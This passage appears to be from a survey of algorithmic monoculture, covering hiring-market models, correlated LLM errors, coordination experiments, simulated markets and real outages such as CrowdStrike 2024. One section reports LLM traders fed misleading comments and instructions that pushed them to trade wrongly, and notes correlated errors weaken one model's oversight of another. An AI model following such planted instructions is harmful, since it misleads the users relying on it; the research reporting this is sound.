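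The effect of sharing a ranking depends on how the errors arise. Under another standard ranking model, Plackett–Luce, it makes no difference whether two firms share a ranking or use independent ones that are equally accurate. With a third kind of error and 15 candidates, the second firm can do better by using its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, cite a proof that the best possible total is at most twice what firms achieve when they choose freely, and that the gap is usually much smaller. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a bound for a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

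### Two sources of information

A firm can get an independent opinion without a manager if its AI agent reads different documents from the other firm's. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 1,000 job seekers, 500 of them highly productive. Two firms have 250 jobs each. Everyone applies to both, and applicants are equally likely to prefer either. Each firm's AI agent reads either CVs or letters. It scores applicants at 1 if they are highly productive and 0 if they are not, plus a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1. CVs and letters are equally informative, and the errors from reading one are independent of the errors from reading the other.

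If both agents read CVs, both firms make offers to the same people. To fill 500 jobs, they must accept everyone who scores above 0.5. 69% of the highly productive applicants pass, and 31% of the others pass by luck, so 69% of the people hired are highly productive.

If one agent reads CVs and the other reads letters, each applicant has two chances to pass. A bar of 0.5 would let too many people through, so the firms must raise it to about 1.05. An unproductive applicant then needs a much larger error in their favour to be hired, and 73% of the people hired are highly productive, which is about 19 more good hires out of 500.

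The gain depends on the two documents being equally informative. If both firms used one score with a typical error about 18% smaller, they would hire as well as they do with two separate scores.

### A market with many firms

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) extends this kind of model to any number of firms and finds a much larger gain from independent judgments. All the firms want the same people, but each firm sees only a score for each applicant, equal to the applicant's true value plus an error. In a monoculture every firm sees the same score, while in a polyculture the errors are independent. The number of jobs is fixed and smaller than the number of applicants. Each firm makes offers to everyone who scores above a cutoff, and applicants take the offer they like best.

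In one of the paper's set-ups, true values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and scoring errors from −0.5 to 0.5, and there are jobs for half the applicants. If all firms share one score, applicants need a score of at least 0.5 to get a job. An applicant with a true value of 0.75 has a one-in-four chance of getting no job, and an applicant with a true value of 0.25 has the same chance of getting one. Adding firms changes neither chance, because they all use the same score.

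If 25 firms judge independently, applicants get a job when the highest of their 25 scores clears the bar, so the bar has to rise to about 0.96. The applicant worth 0.75 is almost certain to get a lucky enough score from at least one firm, but the applicant worth 0.25 has no chance, because even the largest possible error lifts the score only to 0.75. As the number of firms grows, the market comes close to hiring exactly the best half, even though no firm judges better than before or shares information with the others.

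This result holds only if very large errors are rare, meaning that the distribution of errors has a tail thinner than exponential. If very large errors are common, the highest score mostly reflects luck. Hedden and Raghavan cite later work by Peng and Garg showing that, in that case, hiring approaches a lottery as the number of firms grows.

Peng and Garg find that applicants are better off on average in a monoculture, where all firms use the same score, as measured by how much they like the firm they join. Anyone who gets one offer gets offers from every firm and can choose their favourite. In a polyculture, where firms score applicants separately, many people have to settle for whichever firm happened to overrate them. However, a monoculture makes some strong applicants more likely to get no offer as well as more likely to get their first choice.

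A polyculture also rewards people for sending more applications, since each one is another chance of an error in their favour. With a shared score, people need only apply to their favourite. The difference matters in American college admissions, where an application can cost $100. Peng and Garg report that students who sent 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely to have attended a private high school.

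These results assume that firms agree on what makes a good applicant. If one hospital needs a nurse who is calm in emergencies and another needs one who is patient with children, a shared score may give too little weight to both strengths. Peng and Garg expect monoculture to do worse in such cases but don't model them.

### Whether a shared algorithm shuts more people out

In the earlier example of the nurse with a foreign diploma, ten hospitals reject the same person because they use the same model. Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, argue that an arbitrary decision by an algorithm is usually not a moral concern in itself. It becomes one when many institutions use the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data, because a person may then lose a broad range of opportunities for no good reason. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on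 the Same Person*, worry that shared models will build such exclusion into institutions and reinforce existing social hierarchies.

Hedden and Raghavan reply that this overlooks the other applicants. If the ten hospitals have ten vacancies, they will hire ten nurses whichever algorithms they use, so if a different algorithm gets this nurse a job, another nurse goes without one.

They illustrate this with three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms that hire one person each. Suppose we know nothing about the algorithms, so every ranking is equally likely. With one shared algorithm, there are six possible rankings, and C is last, so has no job, in two of them. With two algorithms, there are 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of rankings. C has no job if the first firm to hire ranks A or B first, which happens in four of its six rankings, and the second firm prefers the remaining rival to C, which happens in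 three of its six. That makes 4 × 3 = 12 pairs out of 36, so C's chance of having no job is one in three in both cases.

In a polyculture, a candidate can also miss out on a job even if no firm rates them poorly. Suppose two firms each hire one person. If one ranks the candidates A, C, B and the other ranks them B, C, A, they hire A and B, and C is not hired. If both used a shared algorithm that ranked C second, one firm would hire the top candidate and the other would hire C.

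Hedden and Raghavan also find no general answer to whether monoculture or polyculture is worse for social groups. If every available algorithm ranks some group or other at the bottom, monoculture will shut out a whole group, while polyculture might not. If no algorithm is that biased, monoculture can't shut out a whole group, but polyculture still could through bad luck. They add that discrimination may be easier to detect and correct when a single ranking determines the outcome.

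A shared algorithm need not leave the same people unemployed year after year because, as Hedden and Raghavan point out, a sensible algorithm updates its rankings as people gain experience. A polyculture, in which firms use different algorithms, can leave the same person unemployed even when the rankings change. Suppose two firms each hire one person, and one ranks the candidates A, B, C while the other ranks them C, B, A. B gets no job. If both firms completely reverse their rankings the next year, B still gets no job.

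The reply works for a fixed number of places, each of which only one person can hold, as Hedden and Raghavan say. Jobs and college places roughly fit this, though jobs can stay empty if firms all pursue the same candidates. Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, study this kind of congestion and find that hiring goes much better if firms take their competitors' choices into account instead of just following the algorithm.

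Many other decisions have no quota. A bank can open an account for every customer who passes its checks, and diagnosing one patient correctly doesn't require misdiagnosing another. If ten banks each wrongly refuse 10% of honest customers, a shared algorithm leaves one honest customer in ten without an account at any of them, while independent algorithms would leave one in ten billion. The objection applies fully in these cases. Hedden and Raghavan accept that monoculture can be more exclusionary where opportunities aren't exclusive, and leave medicine and criminal justice to future work.

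The nurse may have a complaint even if the number of jobs is fixed. The one-in-three result assumes that rankings are random, but real algorithms' rankings reflect some information about the candidates. In Peng and Garg's model, monoculture and polyculture leave the same number of people without a job, but under monoculture more of those people deserved one.

### Gaming, lost information and exploration

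A way to game a shared algorithm works at every firm that uses it. Suppose that stuffing a CV with the right keywords adds 10 points to one algorithm's score and nothing to any other's, while a year of study adds 4 points to every score. If all firms use that one algorithm, applicants gain more from the keywords. Hedden and Raghavan accept this but doubt that polyculture, in which firms use different algorithms, solves the problem, because an applicant may prefer a big advantage at one firm to a small advantage at five. If all the firms used the average of five algorithms, the keywords would add only 2 points, and study would be the better choice.

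They take the loss of information more seriously, since one algorithm provides less information than many independent ones. But they doubt that the alternatives are independent. Human managers tend to overrate attractive people and underrate people with foreign accents, and different companies' algorithms are trained on overlapping data. The more such errors overlap, the less a polyculture gains from pooling judgments. Competition should also limit the loss, because a firm can profit by finding the good candidates that the shared algorithm misses. That incentive is weaker where a firm takes years to learn who was a good hire.

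The objection that Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling is that monoculture may explore too little. For example, an app might send each diner to whichever of two restaurants has the better average rating. If the better restaurant has a few bad nights early on, its average falls and the app stops sending people there, so nobody finds out that the rating was wrong. If several apps collect ratings separately, they are less likely to all stop recommending the same restaurant.

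They prove that this holds in general for their model. If each person picks whichever option looks best on the evidence so far, then over a long enough period a single shared pool of evidence is less likely to reveal the better option than several separate pools. This happens even though people with the shared pool see more evidence when they choose.

The proof assumes that nobody experiments, but large online platforms test lower-ranked options. Some users also ignore recommendations or have unusual tastes, and a few of them can generate enough evidence for everyone else.

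Firms also have to explore when hiring, because they can't all hire the same person, so most have to go further down the list. To test whether this was enough exploration, Hedden and Raghavan simulated 100 candidates over 200 rounds of hiring. Polyculture still produced better hires and better evidence about who the best candidates were. The simulation assumed, unrealistically, that every firm learns how well its competitors' employees perform.

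### What combining models can achieve

An ensemble combines several models into one decision, for example by voting or averaging. Hedden and Raghavan argue that an ensemble can give a monoculture the main advantages of a polyculture. In the example of the CVs and letters, suppose both firms give each applicant the same score, based on the average of the two documents. The errors in the two documents partly cancel, and 76% of the people hired are highly productive, compared with 73% when each firm reads a different document.

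Hedden and Raghavan find the same pattern in simulations with 1,000 candidates. Firms hire best when they all use the average of the separate scores, slightly worse when each firm uses its own score (a polyculture), and clearly worse when they share a single ordinary score. Averaging uses all the firms' information in every decision, whereas each firm in a polyculture uses only a small part of it. In the simulation of repeated hiring, averaging produced much better hires than the polyculture and identified the best candidates about equally well.

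But they doubt that anyone can build such an ensemble in practice. One firm may give applicants a personality test while another looks at their social media. A central designer would have to collect all of this for every applicant, though each extra source adds little. To include the judgment of hiring managers, the designer would have to ask every manager about every candidate, and avoiding that work is a major reason firms want an algorithm. Maintaining the ensemble could be just as hard, because if every firm buys the combined score, each has less reason to keep using the separate methods that make it good.

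Averaging also cancels only the errors that differ between models. If each model's error has variance σ² and any two models' errors have correlation ρ, then

variance of the average of *n* models = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

As *n* grows, the last term approaches zero, leaving σ²ρ. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) applies this to simulated trading decisions by seven LLMs. A single model's variance is 0.021, and no ensemble could bring the variance below 0.010. By the formula, five models would reach about 0.012, and adding a sixth would reduce it only slightly.

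The same limit affects whether it is worth having some people use a less accurate model for the sake of variety. *Algorithmic Monoculture in Machine Learning-based Site-Specific Fertilizer Recommendation* (2026) derives a rule for this. Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the expected losses from error of a better and a worse model, and let ρ now be the correlation between the errors of two people who use the same model. With many users, and no overlap between the two models' errors, moving some people to the worse model helps if

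λ > (*r*₂ − *r*₁) ÷ (2ρ*r*₁)

where λ is the extra weight that society gives to errors that add up across users. If the losses are 10 and 11 and ρ is 0.5, variety is worthwhile once λ is above 0.1. But if the two models' errors have a covariance of 4, λ must be above 0.5. At a covariance of 5, a user of the other model shares as much error with you as another user of your own model does, and there is no reason to diversify at all.

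### Why competition may leave models with the same weaknesses

The usual explanation for overlapping errors is that models have similar training data and designs. Roth (2026), in *The AI Efficient Market Hypothesis*, offers another, based on prices. In finance, the efficient market hypothesis implies that easy profits don't last, because traders take them. Roth applies this idea to AI models, arguing that in a competitive market, a simple combination of cheap models should do little better than the best single model available for the same total price. If so, this limits how the models' errors can be distributed.

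Suppose three models cost one cent a question and each is wrong 10% of the time, while the best model costs three cents and is wrong 9% of the time. If the cheap models' errors were independent, a majority vote among them would be wrong only 2.8% of the time for the same three cents, and anyone could outcompete the expensive model by selling that vote. If no one can do this, the errors can't be independent. Roth proves that the errors must then be concentrated on a small fraction of questions, and that models that are affordable together must share a large core of hard questions.

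Roth gets similar results for two other ways of combining models. The first is a router, which sends each question to the model best at that type of question. If one model were much better at law and another at medicine, a router could beat any single model at the same price, so an efficient market can't contain such specialists in common and easily recognised subjects. The second method asks several models and uses a reliable judge to pick the right answer, so it fails only if every model is wrong. If even this method gains little, the models must all be failing on nearly the same questions.

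None of these arguments depends on the models sharing training data or architecture. Two companies could work in isolation and still end up with the same weaknesses if the market has left no profit in combining their products. Roth checked the predictions against commercial models at quarterly intervals, using MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Combining models gained little, errors were strongly concentrated, and few models were specialists.

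The argument shows what must be true of the models if combining them doesn't help, but not what made them that way. The shared core may consist of questions that are hard for any model. *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?* (Zinner, 2026) attributes most joint failure in a large set of test results to such questions. Whatever the cause, these models are poor checks on one another.

If Roth is right, the proposals on both sides of the monoculture debate would help less than their models suggest. An ensemble of commercial models won't perform much better than the best of them, and neither will a polyculture in which each firm picks a different one. The gains in the hiring models came from independent errors, and a competitive market may leave few of those.

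Roth's argument is strongest where buyers can quickly see which answers are right, as on a multiple-choice test. An employer can't check a hiring decision that way, so a useful combination of models might go unnoticed for years. Such tasks may also allow plenty of variety among models. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes research on the "Rashomon effect", which shows that many tasks have a large number of equally accurate models that disagree about individual people.

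## Experiments on whether AI models err and choose alike

The more often two AI models make the same mistake, the less useful one is as a check on the other. Researchers measure how often this happens by giving many models the same questions. They also have models play games and trade with one another to see when their similarity helps or does harm.

### Matching mistakes and matching metaphors

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the multiple-choice answers of more than 350 models. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* reports that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer roughly 60% of the time. If models picked their wrong answers at random, this would happen a third of the time on questions with four options and a ninth of the time on questions with ten.

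Matching mistakes are worse than differing ones, because someone who gets different answers from two models knows that at least one is wrong. When two models give the same wrong answer in 60% of the cases where both err, most of their joint failures come without that warning. Goel and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, which is a problem for anyone who uses one model to check another.

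AI models can respond alike even to open-ended requests, which have no right answer, so neither accuracy nor shared error explains the similarity. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected about 26,000 such requests from real users. In one test, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all of the answers compared time to a river or, less often, to a weaver. Each model repeated itself, and models from different companies resembled one another.

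### How much agreement to expect

A claim that models agree too much needs a baseline, an estimate of how much they would agree if they had no flaws in common. Suppose two models each get 80% of questions right. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on 4% of the questions. Now suppose that half of the questions are easy and half are hard, and that each model gets all of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones right. Each still scores 80%, but even if their mistakes on the hard questions are independent, both are now wrong on 8% of all questions. Someone who ignored difficulty would mistake the extra 4 percentage points for evidence of a shared flaw.

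Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed two large sets of test results, one covering 72 models and the other 451. The models' errors were strongly correlated relative to a baseline that accounted only for accuracy. When the baseline also accounted for how hard each answer option was, and so for wrong options that almost all models tend to choose, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

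Zinner found much the same with 395 models and 27,842 questions. Before adjustment for question difficulty, the typical pair of models scored 0.498 on a measure of agreement where 0 means no more than chance. After adjustment, the typical correlation between two models' remaining errors was −0.018, practically zero. These are different measures, so one can't be subtracted from the other. The study deserves less weight than its size suggests, because only about 4% of possible model pairs had answered enough of the same questions to be compared, and outsiders can't rerun the full analysis from the data Zinner has released. When ten AI services answered 1,500 new questions, a small positive correlation between different companies' models remained.

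Nobody knows in advance how hard a question is, so Jo and colleagues, like Zinner, have to estimate it from how many models get the question wrong. If every model has learned the same falsehood, they all fail the same question, and the estimate attributes their shared error to the question's difficulty. The results therefore don't establish that monoculture among AI models is mostly an illusion.

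Jo and colleagues show that whether models look correlated under their method depends on which other models are analysed. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training, the correlations looked like noise. As they added models from other companies, the similarity among OpenAI's models became visible, because some questions were hard for OpenAI's models but not for the others. Likewise, 40 simple programs of one type, which predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, looked independent until the analysis included other types of program. They also prove that with a flexible enough baseline, any pattern of answers can look independent.

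So the right baseline depends on what you want to know. A hospital that wonders whether a second model will catch the first one's mistakes needs the plain rate of joint failure, 8% in the example above, because the effect on patients is the same whether the cause is a hard question or a shared flaw. The adjusted figure matters to someone deciding whether society needs a wider variety of models, since variety won't help with questions that any model would get wrong. But an adjustment that uses only LLMs can't distinguish questions that are hard in general from those that are especially hard for LLMs. Having people answer the same questions would help to separate the two.

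The evidence is also mixed on whether it helps to buy from different companies. Kim and colleagues link shared errors to shared architectures (the models' basic designs). Zinner grouped models by which ones failed together and found that the groups had almost nothing to do with who made the models. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* gave seven LLMs 64 trading situations and compared the part of each model's trades that the gap between price and value did not explain. This part was more alike in more capable models, and having the same maker made no clear difference. However, seven models make only 21 pairs, which is thin evidence for a general rule.

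### Choosing the same city, or a different one

To test how a reason to agree or differ affects models' answers, Ballestero and colleagues gave 301 people in the United States and 16 LLMs twelve open-ended tasks, such as naming a city, a colour or a positive number. Some of the people could give any valid answer, others could earn a $1 bonus by giving the same answer as a randomly chosen partner, and the rest could earn it by giving a different one. The LLMs got equivalent instructions, with another LLM as the partner, and each LLM did every task 50 times under each set of instructions. The table shows how often two answers matched.

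| | People | Copies of one model | Different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Give any answer** | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| **Match your partner** | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| **Differ from your partner** | 4% | 27% | 8% |

Much of the models' success at matching comes from their tendency to give the same answers by default. Asked for any car manufacturer, they named Toyota 92% of the time, so they could usually match without considering what a partner would choose. This tendency is somewhat weaker than the table suggests, since copies matched 45% of the time when Ballestero and colleagues told them to think thoroughly before giving any answer they liked. But the models also adapted to the task. They chose 1 about 6% of the time when asked for any positive number and 79% of the time when they had to match, presumably because 1 is the obvious choice for matching.

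In theory, differing is easier than matching, because two people who each pick at random from a hundred cities will name the same one only once in a hundred tries. Copies of one model have trouble differing because the reasoning that leads one copy to an unusual answer tends to lead the other there too. In their written reasoning, the models usually decided correctly to choose something obscure, but they often chose the same obscure thing. When they had to name different shapes, their most common answer was a pentagon. The worst performer, Google's Gemma 3 27B, matched its own copy 93% of the time when it was supposed to differ.

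Ballestero and colleagues tried several ways to make the models differ:

- **More randomness.** Most LLMs have a setting called temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of words. At the highest temperature, copies clashed less often when they had to differ, but they also matched less often when they had to match. People still did better at differing, and the models still did better at matching.
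- **Personas.** The models played the parts of 50 of the human participants, using each person's age, gender, occupation, ethnicity and education. This made copies of a model behave a little more like people, but they remained clearly worse at differing. Between different models, personas didn't help with differing at all and made matching worse.
- **Information about the partner.** Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy changed its written reasoning a good deal, but changed the results by only about two percentage points.
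- **An explicit lottery.** When the models first listed up to 100 valid answers and then picked one at random, copies clashed 12% of the time and different models only 3%.

The lottery shows that models can choose differently when someone tells them how. Using different models also cut clashes from 27% to 8%. Giving one model different characters to play reduced clashes much less, which matters because it is the easiest way to make a single system look like many.

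Models find it harder to match each other's answers when the obvious answer depends on culture. Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, reused two sets of questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When asked to match, a mixed group of LLMs did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. The models tended to favour options that were central in some way, while people used a wider range of cues, including personal and cultural ones. Letting the models reason for longer didn't help, but asking them to choose the option with the most cultural relevance to humans raised their scores to the human level or above. Agents that coordinate well with each other may therefore still coordinate badly with the people they work for.

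Newer models may also be much better at choosing different actions when they need to. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had copies of 13 models play about 53,000 one-round games without communicating. Each copy knew the others were the same model. In an illustration with the same payoffs as the earlier invoice example, both agents choose the same option and so do much better than by guessing. The games were scored on a scale where 0 is the result of the worst equilibrium that treats the players alike and 1 is the best possible outcome. In games where the players had to choose different actions, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86, while several smaller open-weight models scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible result.

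These games came with a payoff table and roles for two players, which may have given the copies a way to tell themselves apart that the city-naming task lacked. Still, Sinishaw and colleagues provide good evidence that LLMs can differ. They also found that the open-weight models did much worse in teams of two or three, especially when there were three actions. They didn't test the two leading models in teams because of the cost.

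### How a group of agents settles on a convention

Agents that meet repeatedly can learn from each other, as people do when a convention forms. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) repeatedly paired LLM agents at random within groups of 24 to 200. In each meeting, both agents picked a name from a shared list. They gained if the names matched and lost if they didn't. Each agent had a memory of only its own recent meetings and no information about the rest of the group, yet the whole group came to use a single name.

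Some names won more often than others even when a single agent, tested before any interaction, had no preference among them. A bias audit that tests one agent at a time would therefore miss a bias that arises only when agents interact.

Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used a different name, whatever their partners did. Once there were enough of these committed agents, the whole group switched to their name. The number needed depended on the model and on which name the group was using. This result is more hopeful than Arthur's model of lock-in, in which users choose once and never reconsider. But someone who controls enough agents could use them to overturn a convention that everyone else was happy with. These agents also lose nothing by changing names, whereas a firm that has built its software around a standard would have a lot to lose by switching.

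### A freight market that pushes back

If every agent sends its user to the same supplier, the supplier will run out of room or raise its prices. Tests that ask each model for a single answer don't measure this. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, built a simulated freight market to study the consequences. Every day for 30 days, 50 AI agents each had one load to send and 20 trucking companies to choose from. Each agent saw every company's price, customer rating, size and specialty, and ranked its top three. The load went to the first of the three that still had room that day.

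On the first day, the most popular company was the first choice of 14 to 37 of the 50 agents, depending on the run. The top three companies together got 79% of first choices on average. When agents based on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google chose from the same 20 companies, all three groups had the same favourite.

The market then partly reversed this. The favourite turned loads away, which sent them to the agents' second and third choices, and its price rose. In one run, its share of first choices fell from 74% to about 12%. Agents looking for something cheaper gave work to companies with no ratings, which then earned some. By the end of the month, the top three companies had about 42% of first choices on a running average, compared with 18% if agents had chosen at random. When Ezaki and colleagues made prices adjust more slowly, the favourite took longer to lose its lead but ended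 with a similar share. They conclude that capacity limits caused most of the spreading and that prices determined how fast it happened.

The correction was expensive, with average prices rising by about 80% over the month and the shippers' net gain halving. It was also unreliable, because in some simulated markets the top three companies still had more than 60% of first choices at the end.

Ezaki and colleagues tested four changes to what the agents saw or which models they used. Only showing the agents how much room each company had left that day clearly worked. This mostly prevented the first-day pile-up, cut the top three companies' final share from 46% to 29%, and roughly doubled the shippers' net gain. Total gains rose too, so the shippers' extra gain didn't all come from the trucking companies. The apartment hunters in the earlier example might also benefit if their agents could see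 how many people had already applied for each flat.

Splitting the shippers among three companies' models had no clear effect, although five runs are too few to rule out a modest one. In the city-naming experiment, by contrast, using different models cut clashes by more than two-thirds. The results probably differ because no city is the right answer, so different models tend to name different ones, whereas a cheap and well-rated trucking company is a good choice for almost any shipper. Using a variety of models would then have less effect when the same option is good for everyone.

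The choice of model still made a difference over time. When OpenAI's agents could see up to ten companies, the top three companies' final share was 26% to 31%, but it rose to 43% when the agents could see all 20. With Anthropic's agents, it stayed between 25% and 31% however many companies they saw. So models can agree on the best option on the first day but respond differently once it becomes crowded.

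### Investors who run together, and investors who can't agree

In a bank run, people withdraw their money because they expect others to. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) simulated a similar problem in an investment fund in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, an article published by the European Central Bank that gives its authors' own views. Each investor can take money out early for a small, certain return, or stay in for a larger one. Those who stay do worse as more investors leave. Everyone should leave if the fund's investments are very weak and stay if they are very strong. In between, either outcome can be an equilibrium, and each investor has to guess what the others will do.

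One group of AI investors used Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which action pays best. When there was some risk that the fund would default, they all learned to withdraw their money, even when the fund's investments were strong. They had coordinated perfectly, but on a result that was bad for all of them. Anand and colleagues attribute this to the "hot stove effect", in which a program that loses money by staying becomes more likely to leave. Once it always leaves, it cannot learn that staying usually pays.

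The other group used an LLM. These investors all stayed when the fund was strong and all left when it was weak. When it was neither, they split, although they were identical and had the same instructions. Their written reasoning shows that some expected the others to stay and some expected them to leave. *Ex Machina*, the working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, attributes the split to the lack of a focal point. Neither staying nor leaving stands out in such a fund the way "Paris" does among cities.

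The LLM investors acted more alike when each got its own slightly inaccurate signal of how strong the fund was. A private signal gives an investor a reason to follow a simple rule, such as leaving whenever the signal falls below a certain level, and to expect the others to follow it too. So users of the same model may act more alike when their information differs slightly than when it is identical. Anyone trying to predict a run would need to know what information the investors' agents receive as well as which model they use.

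*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* examines what happens when the information that agents share is false. In a simulated market for a single asset, prices followed the asset's true value more closely as LLMs replaced traders who bought and sold at random. Acting alike helped here because the LLMs were all correcting the same mispricing. The experimenters then gave every LLM eight comments each round claiming that its estimate of the asset's value was 25% to 30% too high. With only LLM traders, the average gap between price and value grew to five to seven times the gap with only random traders. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the comments were neutral.

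The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly measures how readily models follow bad instructions, which is also a realistic danger. Zinner found that severely conflicting instructions made models fail together more than four times as often. Models whose errors overlap little on ordinary questions can still fail together if someone finds a false story or an instruction that works on all of them.

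### From identical prompts to real users

Most of these experiments give every agent nearly the same prompt, whereas real users' prompts differ. Ezaki and colleagues therefore regard the pile-up on the first day of their experiment as an upper limit, since real shippers would have their own contracts, instructions and software. It is unclear how much such differences would help. Personas hardly helped in the experiment on naming cities, but a persona is only a few lines about a person's background, whereas a firm's own records can contain evidence that its competitors don't have. As in the earlier hiring example, two firms that use the same model can still get partly independent judgments if the model reads different documents for each.

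Models can also behave more alike in real use than in tests. In most tests of shared errors, models answer from what they learned in training. But assistants that search the web can all pick up the same false claim if they read the same page, even on the day the claim is published.

Studies of realistic tasks have had mixed results. Ballestero and colleagues cite one in which LLMs assessed CVs more uniformly than human recruiters did, and another in which bargaining through AI agents was no more uniform than bargaining between people. Buyers and sellers want different things and give their agents different instructions, which may be enough to keep the agents from behaving alike.

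Test results also go out of date quickly. Two of the 16 models that Ballestero and colleagues tested were withdrawn before the follow-up experiments were finished. Tests can show that two models would both misread the same foreign nursing diploma, but not how many hospitals rely on those models or how many of those hospitals have someone who would notice the error.

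## Failures on record in crops, software, AI services and markets

Real failures show how far a shared mistake spreads and how long recovery takes. The best-documented examples are older than today's AI systems, and one comes from farming.

### Corn with one weakness, 1970

To produce hybrid corn seed, companies cross two lines of plants and must stop one from pollinating itself. Crews used to do this by pulling off its tassels, the male flowers at the top of the plant. In the 1950s companies began to replace this work with a trait from Texas that stops a plant from making working pollen. Plants inherit the trait only from the mother, so all the seed they produced this way had it. By 1970 about 85% of the corn in the United States had the trait. Farmers could choose among many hybrids from competing companies, but most of those hybrids shared the trait and any weakness that came with it,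 much as two AI assistants with different names can run on the same model.

The gene that stops corn from producing pollen also makes the plant sensitive to a toxin, which was produced by a new strain of the fungus that causes southern corn leaf blight. The strain appeared in Florida early in 1970, and warm, wet weather helped it spread north through the Corn Belt by late summer. The country lost about 15% of its corn, worth roughly $1 billion at the time, and some southern farms lost nearly their whole crop. The average yield fell from 85.9 bushels an acre in 1969 to 72.4 in 1970.

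In 1971 the yield was 88.1 bushels an acre, higher than before the blight. Companies still had ordinary lines of corn, so they went back to pulling tassels by hand and grew extra seed over the winter in warmer places such as Hawaii. They couldn't replace all the vulnerable seed in one winter, but the weather in 1971 suited the fungus less well. Recovery was also easier because farmers buy new seed every year, so each choice of seed lasted only one season.

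In 1961, before the blight, researchers in the Philippines reported that corn with the Texas trait was unusually prone to the disease, but American breeders attributed this to local conditions. No single company had much reason to give up a cheaper method over a danger that had not yet reached its own fields.

### One bad file on 8.5 million computers, 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors computers for signs of attack. It runs in the deepest part of Windows, where a fault stops the whole machine. CrowdStrike also sends out small files that describe new threats, and in 2024 these went to all customers at about the same time. Fast updates are a large part of what customers pay for, because what CrowdStrike learns from an attack on one customer can then protect the rest.

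At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update file for its Falcon security software. The file required Falcon to check 21 pieces of information when the program had only 20, and the attempt to read the missing one crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's estimate. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but a system's share of all computers is a poor guide to the harm it can do. Many of the machines that crashed belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals. Parametrix, a firm that analyses outages for insurers, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion.

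Recovery took days because the computers crashed again whenever they restarted. Technicians had to delete the file by hand, often in person. CrowdStrike reported on 25 July that more than 97% of its customers' Windows machines were back online. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put the cost at $500 million. Other American airlines with the same fault recovered sooner, so the damage depended on each company's preparations as well as the fault they shared.

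Macs and Linux machines were unaffected, as were Windows computers that were off or offline during those 78 minutes. Some customers had kept Falcon one version behind so that others would run into any faults first, but this didn't protect them because the setting applied to the program and not to the threat files. CrowdStrike has since begun releasing the files in stages and letting customers delay them. A customer who delays is safer from a bad file but waits longer for protection from a new attack.

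### When a chatbot's infrastructure fails

AI services also depend on infrastructure that their users never see. OpenAI (2026) traced an outage on 23 July 2026 to an infrastructure provider's faulty network maintenance, which disrupted traffic into and out of one region. ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and the interface through which other companies use OpenAI's models all produced errors for some users.

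The services began to recover after about three and a half hours. Then the provider's automatic defences against denial-of-service attacks, in which somebody floods a network with traffic, caused a second wave of disruption. A rush of returning users, which looks a lot like an attack, may have triggered them. This prolonged the outage, and full recovery came nearly seven hours after the start. The fault affected only one region, which probably explains why many users noticed nothing.

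Such incidents are common. The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026) reported that the 25 July disruption was OpenAI's fourth in four days.

### Three chatbots down on one morning

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok all failed at the same time. Walker (2026) noted that morning, in *Widespread AI outage underway*, that outages are common but that it is unusual for all three to go down together.

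The table combines the times and explanations the companies gave, as reported in Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* and eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*.

| | Start (UTC) | End (UTC) | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude** | about 13:23 | 16:16 | "Infrastructure issue" |
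| **Grok** | 13:30 | about 17:07 | Outage at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee |
| **ChatGPT** | about 14:43 | about 15:17 | Routing error |

All three were therefore having problems for about 34 minutes. ChatGPT had errors again later, and OpenAI warned that some people who controlled Codex from a phone might have to pair the device again.

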